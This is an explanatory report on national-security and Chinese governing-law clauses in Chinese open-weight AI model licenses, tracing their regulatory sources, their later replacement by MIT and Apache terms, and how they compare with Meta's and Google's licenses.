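# National-security and Chinese governing-law clauses in Chinese open model licenses

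## What do the clauses say, and which licenses contain them?

Some Chinese open model licenses forbid uses that harm China's national security or the public interest, and some require disputes to be resolved under Chinese law in Chinese courts. The two clauses often appear together, but a license can have just one. The terms also change between releases, even within a single model family.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (the "weights", a large file of numbers) other people can download and run, whatever the license allows. They can also train it further, build products on it and copy it without the developer's help. The developer still has the license, a document that permits use of the weights under certain conditions. A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, is a short standard text that allows almost any use and names no governing law or court. Some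 developers instead write their own community license, which offers the weights for free but sets conditions on use, scale or territory.

A national-security clause is a use restriction, meaning a term that forbids certain purposes. It forbids harming national security, whether China's by name or unspecified, and often the public interest as well. A governing-law clause fixes which country's or territory's law decides what the license means and whether someone broke it. A forum clause fixes which courts hear disputes, and it is exclusive if no other court may. Suppose a Canadian company builds a product on a Chinese model and the developer objects. The national-security clause bears on whether the company did something forbidden. The governing-law clause picks the law a judge should use to work out what "national security" means, and the forum clause picks the judge. (Whether a Canadian court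 would go along with any of this is a separate problem.)

In nearly all of these licenses, "Chinese law" means the law of the People's Republic of China, excluding Hong Kong and Macau, which have their own legal systems.

### The GLM-130B license, read closely

GLM-130B is a Chinese-English language model with 130 billion parameters, built by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. A company profile, *Zhipu AI*, dates its release to August 2022. The model's license has six short sections, and later GLM licenses reuse most of it.

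*The GLM-130B License* grants users a free, worldwide, "revocable" copyright license for non-commercial research only. It has no termination section or notice period, and it doesn't require any wrongdoing by the user before revocation. On its face, the GLM-130B Model Team could withdraw a user's permission without having to cite national security.

The restrictions are in two sentences. The first bans using, copying, modifying or distributing the model "for any commercial, military, or illegal purposes". The military ban names no country, so on its face it covers China's armed forces as well as other countries'. The second sentence, the national-security clause, bans anything that "may undermine China's national security and national unity", and gives the same protection to "the public interest of society" and to people's rights and interests.

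That second sentence is very broad. "May undermine" covers possible harm as well as actual harm. The public-interest part does not specify which society's interest it means, or limit that interest to security. The license defines only "Licensor" and "Software", so "national security", "national unity" and "public interest" are undefined. Someone who used the model to draft a pamphlet for Taiwanese independence would break no law in most countries, but would struggle to show that the pamphlet was compatible with China's "national unity".

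The governing-law clause in the last section places the license under the laws of the People's Republic of China, so Chinese law determines what the license's vaguest words mean. The same section requires that any dispute "shall be submitted to Haidian District People's Court in Beijing", the local court for Tsinghua's district. The word "exclusive" does not appear, though "shall" leaves little room for another court. A closing note warns that the license may change to "a more comprehensive version", but does not specify whether the new terms would apply to people who already have the weights.

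### What the later GLM licenses kept

ChatGLM-6B and ChatGLM2-6B are much smaller chat models from 2023. Their model teams revised *The ChatGLM-6B License* and *The ChatGLM2-6B License* in the same way. The revised licenses drop the research-only limit, so users can make money from the models, and they now ban only military and illegal purposes. They keep the sentence about China's national security word for word, and they also keep the revocable grant and the choice of mainland Chinese law and the Haidian court.

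Both revised licenses have a Chinese text above the English one, and the two texts differ slightly. The Chinese text forbids acts that endanger 国家安全和国家统一, literally "national security and national unification". The English text includes the words "China's" and "may", but the Chinese names no country and uses only the verb "endanger". The Chinese phrase also refers to the territorial unity of the state, while the English "national unity" could mean social harmony. Neither license specifies which language prevails.

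*The glm-4-9b License*, which covers a 2024 model, no longer includes "China's" in its English text. It bans behavior that "endangers national security and unity" without naming a country. The Chinese wording on this point is the same as in 2023, so a more literal translation is a likelier explanation than a decision by Zhipu to protect every country's security or depoliticize the clause. Chinese law still governs the license and the Haidian court still hears disputes, so a Chinese judge would probably take "national security" to mean China's.

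The GLM-4-9B license also made more substantive changes. It added public order to the protected interests, along with other people's trade secrets, intellectual property, reputation, likeness and property. It required users to follow the laws, policies and ethical standards of the place where they use the model, so a contract governed by Chinese law would require a user in France to follow French rules. Academic research remained free, while commercial users had to register first. Anyone distributing the model or a product that uses it had to display "Built with glm-4".

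The omission of "China's" from the GLM-4-9B license probably meant little. The CogVideoX Model Team's *The CogVideoX License* (2024), for a video-generation model from the same company, kept the older English wording, including "China's", in the same year. It also kept the military ban, the revocable grant, Chinese law and the Haidian court. It added commercial terms that required users to register for a basic license, which covered services with up to a million visits a month, and required larger services to negotiate. A copy of the license accompanies CogVideoX-Fun V1.5, which an Alibaba team published, so someone who downloads a model from Alibaba's page can receive a license containing Zhipu's national-security clause.

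### Whose security, and who decides

The *Yi Series Models Community License Agreement*, version 2.1 of November 23, 2023, covers the Yi models from 01.AI, a Beijing company. It forbids use for "harming national security" without naming a country. It also forbids use for terrorism, extremism, incitement to hatred, pornography and "false harmful information". A separate term bans military use.

The grammar of the Yi clause matters more than its failure to name a country. In the GLM licenses, the national-security ban stands alone, so an act that is legal everywhere could still breach it. The Yi license gives harming national security as an example of a purpose that the law already prohibits. That looks narrower, because the developer would have to point to a law the user had broken.

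The agreement defines "Laws and Regulations" as those of mainland China, excluding Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan "for the purposes of this Agreement only". Users must comply with those laws and with the "applicable legal requirements" of other places. The word "applicable" modifies only the other places' requirements, so on a literal reading, a Toronto company that has never done business in China promises to obey mainland Chinese law when it uses the model, even if that law would not otherwise apply to it. The definition therefore restores most of what the clause seemed to give up. The agreement also has no rule for a user whose own government requires something that Chinese law forbids.

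Companies that wanted to sell products built on Yi needed a second license, which 01.AI released the same day. The *Yi Series Models Commercial License Agreement* (2023), version 1.0, bans breaking the laws "of any applicable country or region" and again gives endangering national security as an example. The word "applicable" qualifies every country, including China, so this agreement drops the literal promise to obey Chinese law everywhere.

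The commercial agreement also gives 01.AI control over how the terms work. As far as the law permits, 01.AI has "the ultimate interpretation right" over them, which would include deciding what endangers national security. It may report violations to "the relevant authorities" on its own reasonable judgment, and it may end the agreement if the licensee joins any legal action against it over the models. It could report details from the application form, which asks for the licensee's name, a contact person, a phone number, a country and city, and the specific commercial use. Licensees must not send 01.AI any data collected in China, including state secrets and anything related to national security, a term that seems meant to protect the company from its own customers.

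Both Yi agreements require the parties to negotiate before they sue. If talks fail, the case goes to the people's court "at the location of" 01.AI, and mainland Chinese law governs.

Baichuan 2's model card, the web page that describes the model, contains a request about national security that could be mistaken for a license clause. Baichuan, another Beijing company, released the models on September 6, 2023, according to Yuan, in *Chinese AI startup Baichuan announces open-source Baichuan 2*. On the card, Baichuan writes that it will "strongly call on all users" not to use the models for activities that harm "national / social security" or break the law. It also asks them not to use the models in internet services that have not gone through security reviews and filings, and hopes that everyone "can abide by this principle".

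The appeal on the card is not, on its face, a license term. It uses "call on", "ask" and "hope" rather than the language of obligation, and it is separate from the card's description of the license, which directs users to follow both Apache 2.0 and the Baichuan 2 community license. The conditions listed there are commercial: a company and its affiliates must have fewer than a million daily users, must not be software or cloud providers, and must not pass the commercial license on. The card names neither a governing law nor a court.

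### Chinese law without a national-security clause

Alibaba's licenses are the clearest evidence that a license can have one kind of clause without the other. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023), released on August 3, and *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), released on September 19, have Chinese governing-law clauses but no national-security clause, and neither bans military use. Alibaba wrote the first license for earlier models and later used it for Qwen2-72B-Instruct too. The second covers Qwen2.5-72B, among others.

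Both licenses require a company with more than 100 million monthly users to request a separate license. The 2023 version forbids using the model to improve other large language models, and the 2024 version replaces that ban with a requirement to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". Both include a warning that export controls in China, the United States or elsewhere may apply, and both require users to follow applicable laws. That requirement could cover a Chinese security law, but only for users the law already applies to.

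On disputes, though, Alibaba's texts are stricter than Zhipu's. Chinese law governs "without regard to conflict of law principles". Courts use those principles to choose between legal systems, and setting them aside is meant to stop a court from applying another jurisdiction's law. Both licenses also exclude the UN treaty on international sales of goods. The courts of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, have "exclusive jurisdiction", and these terms survive if Alibaba terminates the license. Alibaba may terminate for breach, but the grant does not contain the word "revocable".

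DeepSeek (2023) chose nearly the same dispute terms in version 1.0 of its license, from October 23, 2023: Chinese law, no conflict-of-law principles, no UN sales treaty, and exclusive jurisdiction for the courts where its Hangzhou company has its seat. The grant is far more generous than Zhipu's. It is perpetual and "irrevocable", although DeepSeek reserves a right to restrict use that violates the license, "remotely or otherwise". (How anyone would remotely restrict a file on somebody else's computer is not explained.)

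An attachment lists the forbidden uses, and distributors must pass the list on to later users as enforceable terms. The list includes military use but not national security. The closest item is a ban on generating or spreading "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements". The license does not define "inappropriate" or name a regulator. A court in Hangzhou might well look to Chinese content rules, and politically sensitive text could then count as a breach. A user elsewhere could argue that "applicable" means the rules of the place where the content appears. The wording supports both readings, so it would be wrong to list the ban as a national-security clause, but treating it as ordinary boilerplate would somewhat understate its possible reach.

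For Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image-generation model released on September 28, 2025, Tencent (2025) chose a different legal system. The license is governed by Hong Kong law and gives Hong Kong courts exclusive jurisdiction. It does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and any use of the model or its output there is "unlicensed and unauthorized". Like Alibaba, Tencent requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request a separate license.

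Tencent's list of forbidden uses includes military purposes but has no national-security item. It also bars uses that violate or show disrespect for the social ethics and "moral standards of other countries or regions". A similar phrase in the Yi license follows a mention of mainland China, but Tencent's list names no country before the phrase, so it is unclear which country "other" excludes. Taken literally, the item is also harder to obey than a ban on harming one country's security, because a picture that is unremarkable in one country can be offensive in another. Tencent reserves the right to update the list.

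### The licenses side by side

A license covers particular releases, and later releases often carry very different terms. The revised ChatGLM-6B license, for example, explicitly excludes ChatGLM2-6B and everything after it. According to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026), many Chinese developers moved to MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model under MIT. Alibaba Cloud's list of model licenses, *开源模型协议条款说明* ("notes on open-source model license terms"), puts DeepSeek-V3 under DeepSeek's own license and R1 under MIT. It also lists MIT for Zhipu's models from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.1, and the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* reports the same license for GLM-5.2. Willison's *tencent/Hy3* (2026) notes that Tencent released its Hy3 language model under Apache 2.0 in July 2026.

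IntuitionLabs' *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) describes a custom commercial license for GLM-5.3 that includes a security review for companies above a revenue threshold, while the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard MIT license. A security review differs from a national-security clause, but it is a reason to check each release's license.

| Model and license version | Date | National-security wording (English text) | Governing law | Court | Later release without these terms |
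|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | 2022 | "China's national security and national unity" | Mainland China | Haidian District, Beijing | GLM-4.5 (2025), MIT |
| ChatGLM-6B and ChatGLM2-6B, revised licenses | 2023 | Same as GLM-130B | Mainland China | Haidian District, Beijing | GLM-4.5 (2025), MIT |
| GLM-4-9B | 2024 | "national security and unity", no country named | Mainland China | Haidian District, Beijing | GLM-4.5 (2025), MIT |
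| CogVideoX | 2024 | Same as GLM-130B | Mainland China | Haidian District, Beijing | GLM-4.5 (2025), a language model, is MIT |
| Yi, community license 2.1 | Nov 23, 2023 | "harming national security", no country named | Mainland China | People's court at 01.AI's location | Yi-1.5 (2024), Apache 2.0 |
| Yi, commercial license 1.0 | Nov 23, 2023 | "endangering national security", no country named | Mainland China | People's court at 01.AI's location | Yi-1.5 (2024), Apache 2.0 |
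| Baichuan 2, model card only | Sept 6, 2023 | An appeal not to harm "national / social security" | None on the card | None on the card | No binding term on the card to drop |
| Tongyi Qianwen license | Aug 3, 2023 | None | Mainland China | Hangzhou, exclusive | Qwen3 (2025), Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen license | Sept 19, 2024 | None | Mainland China | Hangzhou, exclusive | Qwen3 (2025), Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek license 1.0 | Oct 23, 2023 | None; bars "inappropriate content" | Mainland China | Seat of DeepSeek's Hangzhou company, exclusive | DeepSeek-R1 (2025), MIT |
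| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | Sept 28, 2025 | None; bars disrespect for other countries' moral standards | Hong Kong | Hong Kong, exclusive | Hy3 (2026), a language model, is Apache 2.0 |

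## Why did developers adopt these terms, and why did many drop them?

The wording of the national-security clauses comes from Chinese internet law, but no Chinese rule seems to have required developers to put it in a license. Alibaba and DeepSeek worked under the same rules and left it out. Zhipu and 01.AI probably included it out of caution, and at least some developers copied terms from other companies. From 2024 onward many developers switched to MIT or Apache 2.0, although the regulations remained in force. Several went back to custom licenses in 2026, mainly to set conditions for large hosting companies.

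### Where the phrases come from

The oldest source is the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, which covers anyone who uses networks in China. Its article numbers here come from the version in force when developers wrote these licenses. The deep synthesis provisions took effect on January 10, 2023, and cover online services that use AI to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. The interim measures on generative AI, which regulators published on July 13, 2023, took effect on August 15 and cover services for the public in mainland China.

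| Chinese phrase | Literal English | Chinese rule | License with the same or similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 国家安全、社会公共利益 | national security, the public interest of society | Cybersecurity Law, Article 1 | GLM-130B (2022), revised ChatGLM2-6B (2023) |
| 破坏国家统一 | undermining national unity | Cybersecurity Law, Article 12; 2023 measures, Article 4 | GLM-130B (2022), revised ChatGLM2-6B (2023) |
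| 尊重社会公德和伦理道德 | respect social morality and ethics | Deep synthesis provisions, Article 4; 2023 measures, Article 4 | Yi community license 2.1 (2023), identical |
| 虚假有害信息 | false and harmful information | 2023 measures, Article 4 | Yi community license 2.1 (2023), identical |

Zhipu's clause most closely resembles the Cybersecurity Law. Article 1 lists national security, then the public interest of society, then the rights and interests of citizens and organizations. The GLM-130B license protects nearly the same things in the same order, and adds national unity, which appears in Article 12's list of forbidden acts. The license's odd phrase "the public interest of society" is a literal translation of a stock Chinese legal term. Chinese statutes use such wording so often, though, that the clause can't be traced to a single law.

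The *Yi Series Models Community License Agreement* matches the regulations most clearly. Its Chinese text requires users to 尊重社会公德和伦理道德 ("respect social morality and ethics"), the exact phrase used in Article 4 of both the deep synthesis provisions and the 2023 measures. Article 12 of the Cybersecurity Law has only the first half, "respect social morality". The license's list of prohibited purposes, from terrorism to false harmful information, also follows the 2023 measures in nearly the same words and order. Both texts list these items as examples of things the law already prohibits, so the grammar that seemed to narrow Yi's national-security clause probably came from the measures too.

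01.AI also describes its work in the regulators' terms. Article 7 of the measures requires providers to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, and in the Yi license 01.AI claims all four qualities for its data and algorithms. Whoever drafted the license almost certainly consulted the measures.

01.AI copied only part of Article 4. The Yi license leaves out the article's requirement of "core socialist values" and its ban on content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country. It also adds the legal requirements of other countries, so it reads like a domestic rule edited for foreign users.

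### Did regulation require the clauses?

The newer regulations came too late to explain the first clause. GLM-130B came out in August 2022. If its license was released with the weights, it came three months before the final deep synthesis provisions and almost a year before the generative AI measures. Zhipu's lawyers could have read a draft of the deep synthesis provisions, which had been public since January 2022, but the draft was not binding. Of the three, only the Cybersecurity Law was already in force.

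Article 12 of that law forbids people who use networks from endangering national security online. The ban applies whether or not a license repeats it, so a user in Shanghai has the same duty under an MIT license as under Zhipu's. Article 12 does not require software developers to include the ban in their licenses.

The ChatGLM2-6B license is weak evidence for the regulatory explanation. The ChatGLM2-6B Model Team edited it on July 14, 2023, the day after regulators published the generative AI measures, but the English sentence about China's national security was already there and the team did not change it. The team also loosened the license by dropping the research-only limit, and we can't tell from the date alone why it made the edit.

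The 2023 measures probably did not require the clauses in later licenses, such as Yi's, because their scope is limited. Under Article 2, they apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. The article exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A developer that only publishes weights therefore seems to fall outside the measures, as does a Canadian company with no mainland users. A developer that publishes weights would be covered if it also ran a public chatbot in China, as many of these companies do.

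The deep synthesis provisions are more open to argument because they also place duties on "technical supporters", the organizations that provide technical support for a service. If a Chinese company builds a public service on a developer's weights, a regulator could argue that the developer is a technical supporter. But those duties concern matters such as data management, security and filing, and none of them prescribes the text of a model license.

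According to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, Article 9 of the 2023 measures requires service providers to make agreements with users that define each side's rights and obligations. This is the closest thing to a drafting requirement, but it doesn't require a license for downloaded weights to mention national security. A company lawyer who had just written a chatbot's user agreement might reasonably have reused its terms in a model license, though this is a guess.

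Other companies' licenses are stronger evidence that the measures did not require a national-security clause. DeepSeek's license of October 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen license of September 2024 both came out after the measures took effect, and neither has one. If the measures had required the clause, two of China's most prominent AI developers would have been openly violating them.

### What developers copied, and what they explained

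A developer could still have had good reason to be careful. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the Chinese government can stop companies from releasing weights "whether through legal or other means". A company might therefore include a national-security sentence because it takes no effort and shows regulators that the company has thought about the risk. This is the most plausible explanation for the clauses, but it is an inference, since neither Zhipu's licenses nor the Yi community license gives a reason for them.

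OrionStar evidently adapted its community license from 01.AI's text. The license, dated January 21, 2024 and included in OrionStar's *Orion-14B Model Commercial License Application* (2024), covers the company's own models, but its definition of "Agreement" refers to the use, reproduction and distribution of 01.AI's "Yi Series Models". OrionStar apparently replaced the name in the title and missed it a few lines later. So a clause in a license doesn't show that the company's lawyers considered it and decided they needed it.

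DeepSeek did explain its license, although that license had only the governing-law and forum clauses. When it announced R1 in January 2025, it wrote that it had based its earlier license on common industry practice but had since found that a non-standard license could be harder for developers to understand. None of the three sets of rules fixes the governing law or court for a model license either, so the simplest explanation for those clauses is that a company would rather litigate at home, under law its own lawyers know.

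### The appeals about security assessment and filing

One request on the model cards does stem from a specific rule. Three weeks after the generative AI measures took effect, Baichuan asked users not to use Baichuan 2 in internet services that had not undergone security reviews and filings.

Article 17 of those measures covers generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", in practice those that could spread opinions widely or organize people. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator. The filing procedure comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must submit information including its name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report.

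The duty falls on whoever runs the service. If a startup in Chengdu builds a public chatbot on Baichuan 2, the startup has to do the assessment and filing, and Baichuan can't do them in advance for everyone who downloads the weights. The appeal reminds Chinese users of a duty they already have, and may help Baichuan show that it warned them if one of them ignores it. A company in Toronto with no users in mainland China doesn't have to file anything.

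A case that Just Security describes fits this division of responsibility. The Hangzhou Internet Court held a platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement after its users generated images of the Japanese character Ultraman. The defendant was the platform's operator, not the developer of the underlying model. The court found that the platform had breached both the deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures. It relied on the fact that the platform had adapted an open-source model, served end users directly and made money from the results.

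### The move to standard licenses

01.AI was one of the first to drop its clauses. On May 13, 2024, less than six months after version 2.1 of the Yi community license, it released Yi-1.5 under Apache 2.0. The generative AI measures had not changed in the meantime, so if 01.AI ever believed that the law required its national-security clause, it had apparently stopped believing that by then. The company's page for the models, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, now describes the code and weights of the whole Yi series as Apache-licensed.

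On September 19, 2024, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B under its own license, which specifies Chinese law and Hangzhou courts, and most of the smaller Qwen2.5 models under Apache 2.0. The same regulations applied to all of these models, so the choice of license followed each model's size and commercial value. Alibaba released the Qwen3 generation in April 2025, and IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) reports that all of it, including the largest model, uses Apache 2.0.

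DeepSeek's change was the most influential. It released R1 under MIT on January 20, 2025, and on March 24 it also used MIT for V3-0324, an update to V3, which had originally carried the DeepSeek license. Brand and Lambert attribute the wider shift that year to R1. That plausibly explains Zhipu's switch to MIT with GLM-4.5, but not 01.AI's move, which came eight months before R1's release.

Developers had commercial reasons to make their models easy to adopt. Webster notes that DeepSeek's success showed Chinese startups how an open release could help them attract investment and talent. A shortage of advanced chips also makes it hard for these startups to serve many users while training their next model. A foreign company's lawyers already know MIT and Apache 2.0, but they would have to discuss a clause about China's "national unity".

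Dropping the clause also changed little for the Chinese government at home, because the Cybersecurity Law still binds users in China and the rules for public AI services still bind the companies that run them.

The OpenAtom Foundation's *OpenAtom Model License, Version 1.0*, a standard license from a Chinese open-source foundation, also has no national-security clause and names no governing law or court. The phone maker vivo used it for its BlueLM-7B-Chat-32K model. The license's only limit on what a model may be used for is a ban on unlawful uses "under the applicable law". Its permissions are irrevocable except in specified cases, and a first-time violator who stops within 30 days of receiving notice regains the license.

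The OpenAtom license addresses Chinese law in its language clause. The Chinese and English texts have equal force, but the Chinese text prevails if the laws of China, including those of Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, apply to the interpretation. The drafters evidently expected that another country's law might apply and chose not to prevent it. A Chinese foundation that wanted a license for Chinese developers thus found neither a national-security clause nor a governing-law clause necessary.

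### The custom licenses of 2026

In 2026 some of the leading Chinese developers started writing their own terms again. The new conditions mostly target "Model as a Service" companies, which run a model on their own servers and sell access to it.

The license on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page begins much like the MIT license. A company that runs certain services and has more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Very large products must also display the name "Kimi K3". Internal use is exempt from both conditions. The license requires users to follow "applicable laws and regulations", but has no national-security, governing-law or forum clause.

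Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 25, 2026, after Kimi K3 was already out. Brand and Lambert quote its new condition, which matches Moonshot's word for word except in two places. Z.ai sets the threshold at $10 billion instead of $20 million, and it requires the company to pass "Z.AI's security review" instead of signing an agreement. Developers were clearly still copying each other's terms after OrionStar.

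The phrase "security review" more likely refers to cybersecurity than to national security, although it sounds like a return of the national-security clause. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of cybersecurity risk, and noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the model more than tripled its predecessor's results on exploiting software flaws. Still, the clause lets Z.ai "reasonably" determine the review's scope and method, so a company can't know beforehand what Z.ai will ask about. The threshold is also odd for a safety measure, because a small hosting firm could sell access to hackers without any review, while Amazon or Microsoft would need one.

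noze describes the rest of the GLM-5.3 license as nearly identical to MIT, with the review as its only added condition. On that account it has no national-security, governing-law or forum clause. The lack of a governing-law clause causes a problem of its own. Brand and Lambert point out that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", while the Chinese text uses 关联方, a term with a definition in Chinese law. A governing-law clause would have told a large company whether that definition applied to it.

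The table covers the main releases of 2026. "Unconfirmed" means published descriptions of the license cover its commercial terms but do not show whether it has these clauses.

| Model (2026) | License | Main condition | National-security clause | Governing-law or forum clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Agreement for hosting companies above $20 million | No | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own, close to MIT | Security review for hosting companies above $10 billion | No, on noze's account | No, on noze's account |
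| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Keep the license notice | No | No |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Agreement above a revenue threshold; prohibited uses | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Standard Apache terms | No | No |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Alibaba's own | Separate license for some companies above $50 million | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Hy4 preview | Apache 2.0 | Standard Apache terms | No | No |

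Tencent moved in the opposite direction from Moonshot and Z.ai. The model card for *Hy3-preview* listed its license only as "other", but Tencent released the finished Hy3 under Apache 2.0. *Tencent releases Hy4 preview* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that Hy4 preview came out under the same license on August 28. Neither model's license therefore specifies Hong Kong law and courts, which Tencent chose for Hunyuan Image 3.0 in 2025.

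MiniMax's licenses have become stricter with each model generation. IntuitionLabs lists MiniMax's M1 under Apache 2.0 and M2 under a modified MIT license that requires only very large users to display the model's name. M3's license adds a revenue threshold and a list of prohibited uses, but the list has no national-security clause. ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces an earlier MiniMax license whose prohibited uses begin with content that "applicable laws" forbid, a more neutral opening than Zhipu's.

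Alibaba has again licensed models of the same generation differently depending on their size. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that the custom license for the largest model applies its $50 million threshold to hosting companies and providers of an "AI work assistant". Both of Alibaba's earlier custom licenses gave the courts of Hangzhou exclusive jurisdiction, so a company that wants to use the largest Qwen3.8 model should check whether the new license does too.

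## How do the terms compare with Western licenses, and are the models still open source?

Most terms in the Chinese licenses have close American counterparts. Meta's Llama licenses also specify the developer's home law and courts, ban military use and require the largest companies to ask for permission. But neither Meta nor Google forbids users from harming one named country's security or unity. Under the standard definitions of open source, a use restriction disqualifies a license no matter who wrote it, but a choice of Chinese law does not.

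### Home law and home courts

Meta's July 2023 license for Llama 2 applies California law "without regard to choice of law principles" and excludes the UN sales treaty (Meta, 2023). Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) has the same sentence and gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction. Users in the European Economic Area get their license from Meta's Irish company, but their disputes also fall under California law and must go to California's courts.

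The clause in DeepSeek's October 2023 license matches Meta's almost word for word, but replaces California law with "PRC laws" and California's courts with those of DeepSeek's seat. DeepSeek most likely adapted an American clause. It later said the license followed common industry practice, which was accurate at least on this point.

Alibaba seems to have followed Meta as well. Its license of August 3, 2023 came sixteen days after the Llama 2 license and shared two of that license's more unusual terms, a user threshold and a ban on using the model to improve other large language models. Meta replaced the ban with a naming rule in the Llama 3.1 license of July 2024, and Alibaba replaced its own with a display rule two months later.

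Google's terms for its Gemma models (2024) also specify California law, with exclusive jurisdiction for the courts of Santa Clara County. The exception is OpenRAIL, a family of AI licenses that grant broad permission but list forbidden uses, and that require distributors to pass those restrictions on to later users. For example, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the license for the image generator Stable Diffusion, names no governing law or court.

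### Thresholds, territory and changing policies

| License | Law and court | Military ban | User threshold | Territorial exclusion | Licensor's later control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | California, exclusive | Yes | 700 million monthly users | None | Use policy on Meta's website |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | California, exclusive | Yes | 700 million monthly users | EU-based users of multimodal models | Use policy on Meta's website |
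| Gemma terms (2024) | California, exclusive | No | None | None | Use policy on Google's website; right to restrict use remotely |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M (August 2022) | None | No | None | None | Right to update the model and restrict use remotely |

Meta's threshold of 700 million users is seven times as high as Alibaba's or Tencent's, but works similarly. The Llama 4 license counts users only in the month before the model's release, so a startup that passes the threshold later keeps its rights to that version. Tencent copied Meta's sentence, including this detail, in its November 2024 license for Hunyuan-Large, a language model.

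Some Western and Chinese licenses also exclude Europe, in different ways. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. End users of products that contain the models are exempt. Tencent's license for Hunyuan Image 3.0 (2025) instead excludes use within the EU, wherever the user is based. On the wording alone, a Boston company's office in Paris may use Llama 4 but not Hunyuan Image, and the reverse holds for a Paris company's office in Boston.

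The Llama licenses incorporate the use policy by linking to it, and Meta refers users to the "most recent copy" online. The Llama 4 license does not expressly allow Meta to amend its terms, so it is unclear whether a later edit to the policy would bind someone who already has the weights. By contrast, Tencent has an explicit right to update the list for Hunyuan Image 3.0.

### Did Meta and Google drop these terms in 2026?

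The models are still open source only in part. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) confirms. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) called this a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". Google reportedly made the same change with Gemma 4.

Two months later, Meta released the far larger Muse Spark Open under its own new license. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes the license as having "limited commercial terms". In *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, Riley (2026) reports that the license bars military and critical-infrastructure uses. It also requires companies that sell access to a hosted copy to make a separate deal with Meta once their gross revenue tops $20 million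 in 12 months, according to Riley. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, gives the threshold as $20 million a month, twelve times as high, so a hosting company near either figure would need to check the license itself.

If Riley's figure is right, it equals the threshold that Moonshot AI set for Kimi K3 three months earlier, and American companies may now be copying Chinese license terms too. Like Alibaba, Meta now offers standard terms for a small model and custom terms for a large one. The Llama and older Gemma licenses still matter to people who use those models, and American companies still use restrictive licenses.

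### Is there a Western national-security clause?

The closest Western wording is in Llama's use policy, which bans military uses, espionage, and activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting weapons and military technology. A developer in Brazil who downloads Llama 4 therefore accepts limits that the US government wrote to protect American security.

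The American arms rules cover weapons and come with a published list of controlled items, so a developer can check whether a radar component is on it. The GLM-130B license (2022) could apply to an essay about Tibet, and there is no similar way to check whether the essay "may undermine" China's national unity. The Llama and Gemma terms and CreativeML Open RAIL-M contain nothing comparable to the protection of "national unity".

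Meta comes closer to favoring one state in how it applies its terms than in the terms themselves. In November 2024, days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model, Meta announced that US agencies and contractors could use Llama for defense and national-security work. It extended the permission to some close US allies. The public ban on military use remains in the Llama 4 policy of April 2025, so these permissions are exceptions to it.

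A Chinese critic could fairly call Meta's waiver a national-security preference, but it gives some users extra permissions, whereas Zhipu's GLM clause restricts every user. Someone who uses Llama to write pamphlets against the Pentagon's budget, for example, breaks no term that protects American security.

### What DeepSeek changed in the OpenRAIL text

DeepSeek's October 2023 license almost certainly descends from CreativeML Open RAIL-M, the license for Stable Diffusion. The two share whole paragraphs, including most of the preamble. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that the Stable Diffusion license was itself adapted from the one for BLOOM, a multilingual model from an international research project.

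| Subject | CreativeML Open RAIL-M (August 2022) | DeepSeek license 1.0 (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Justice, policing, immigration and asylum | Bans generating information for these processes | Removed |
| Medical advice and interpreting medical results | Banned | Removed |
| Military use | No item | Banned "in any way" |
| Regulated content | No item | Bans "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements" |
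| Personal information | Bans spreading information that can be used to harm someone | Bans spreading it without authorization or for "unreasonable use" |
| Illegal use | Bans breaking applicable law | Also bans infringing third parties' lawful rights and interests |
| Model updates | Licensor may update the model; users should try to run the latest version | Removed |
| Law and court | None | Mainland Chinese law; courts at the seat of DeepSeek's Hangzhou company |

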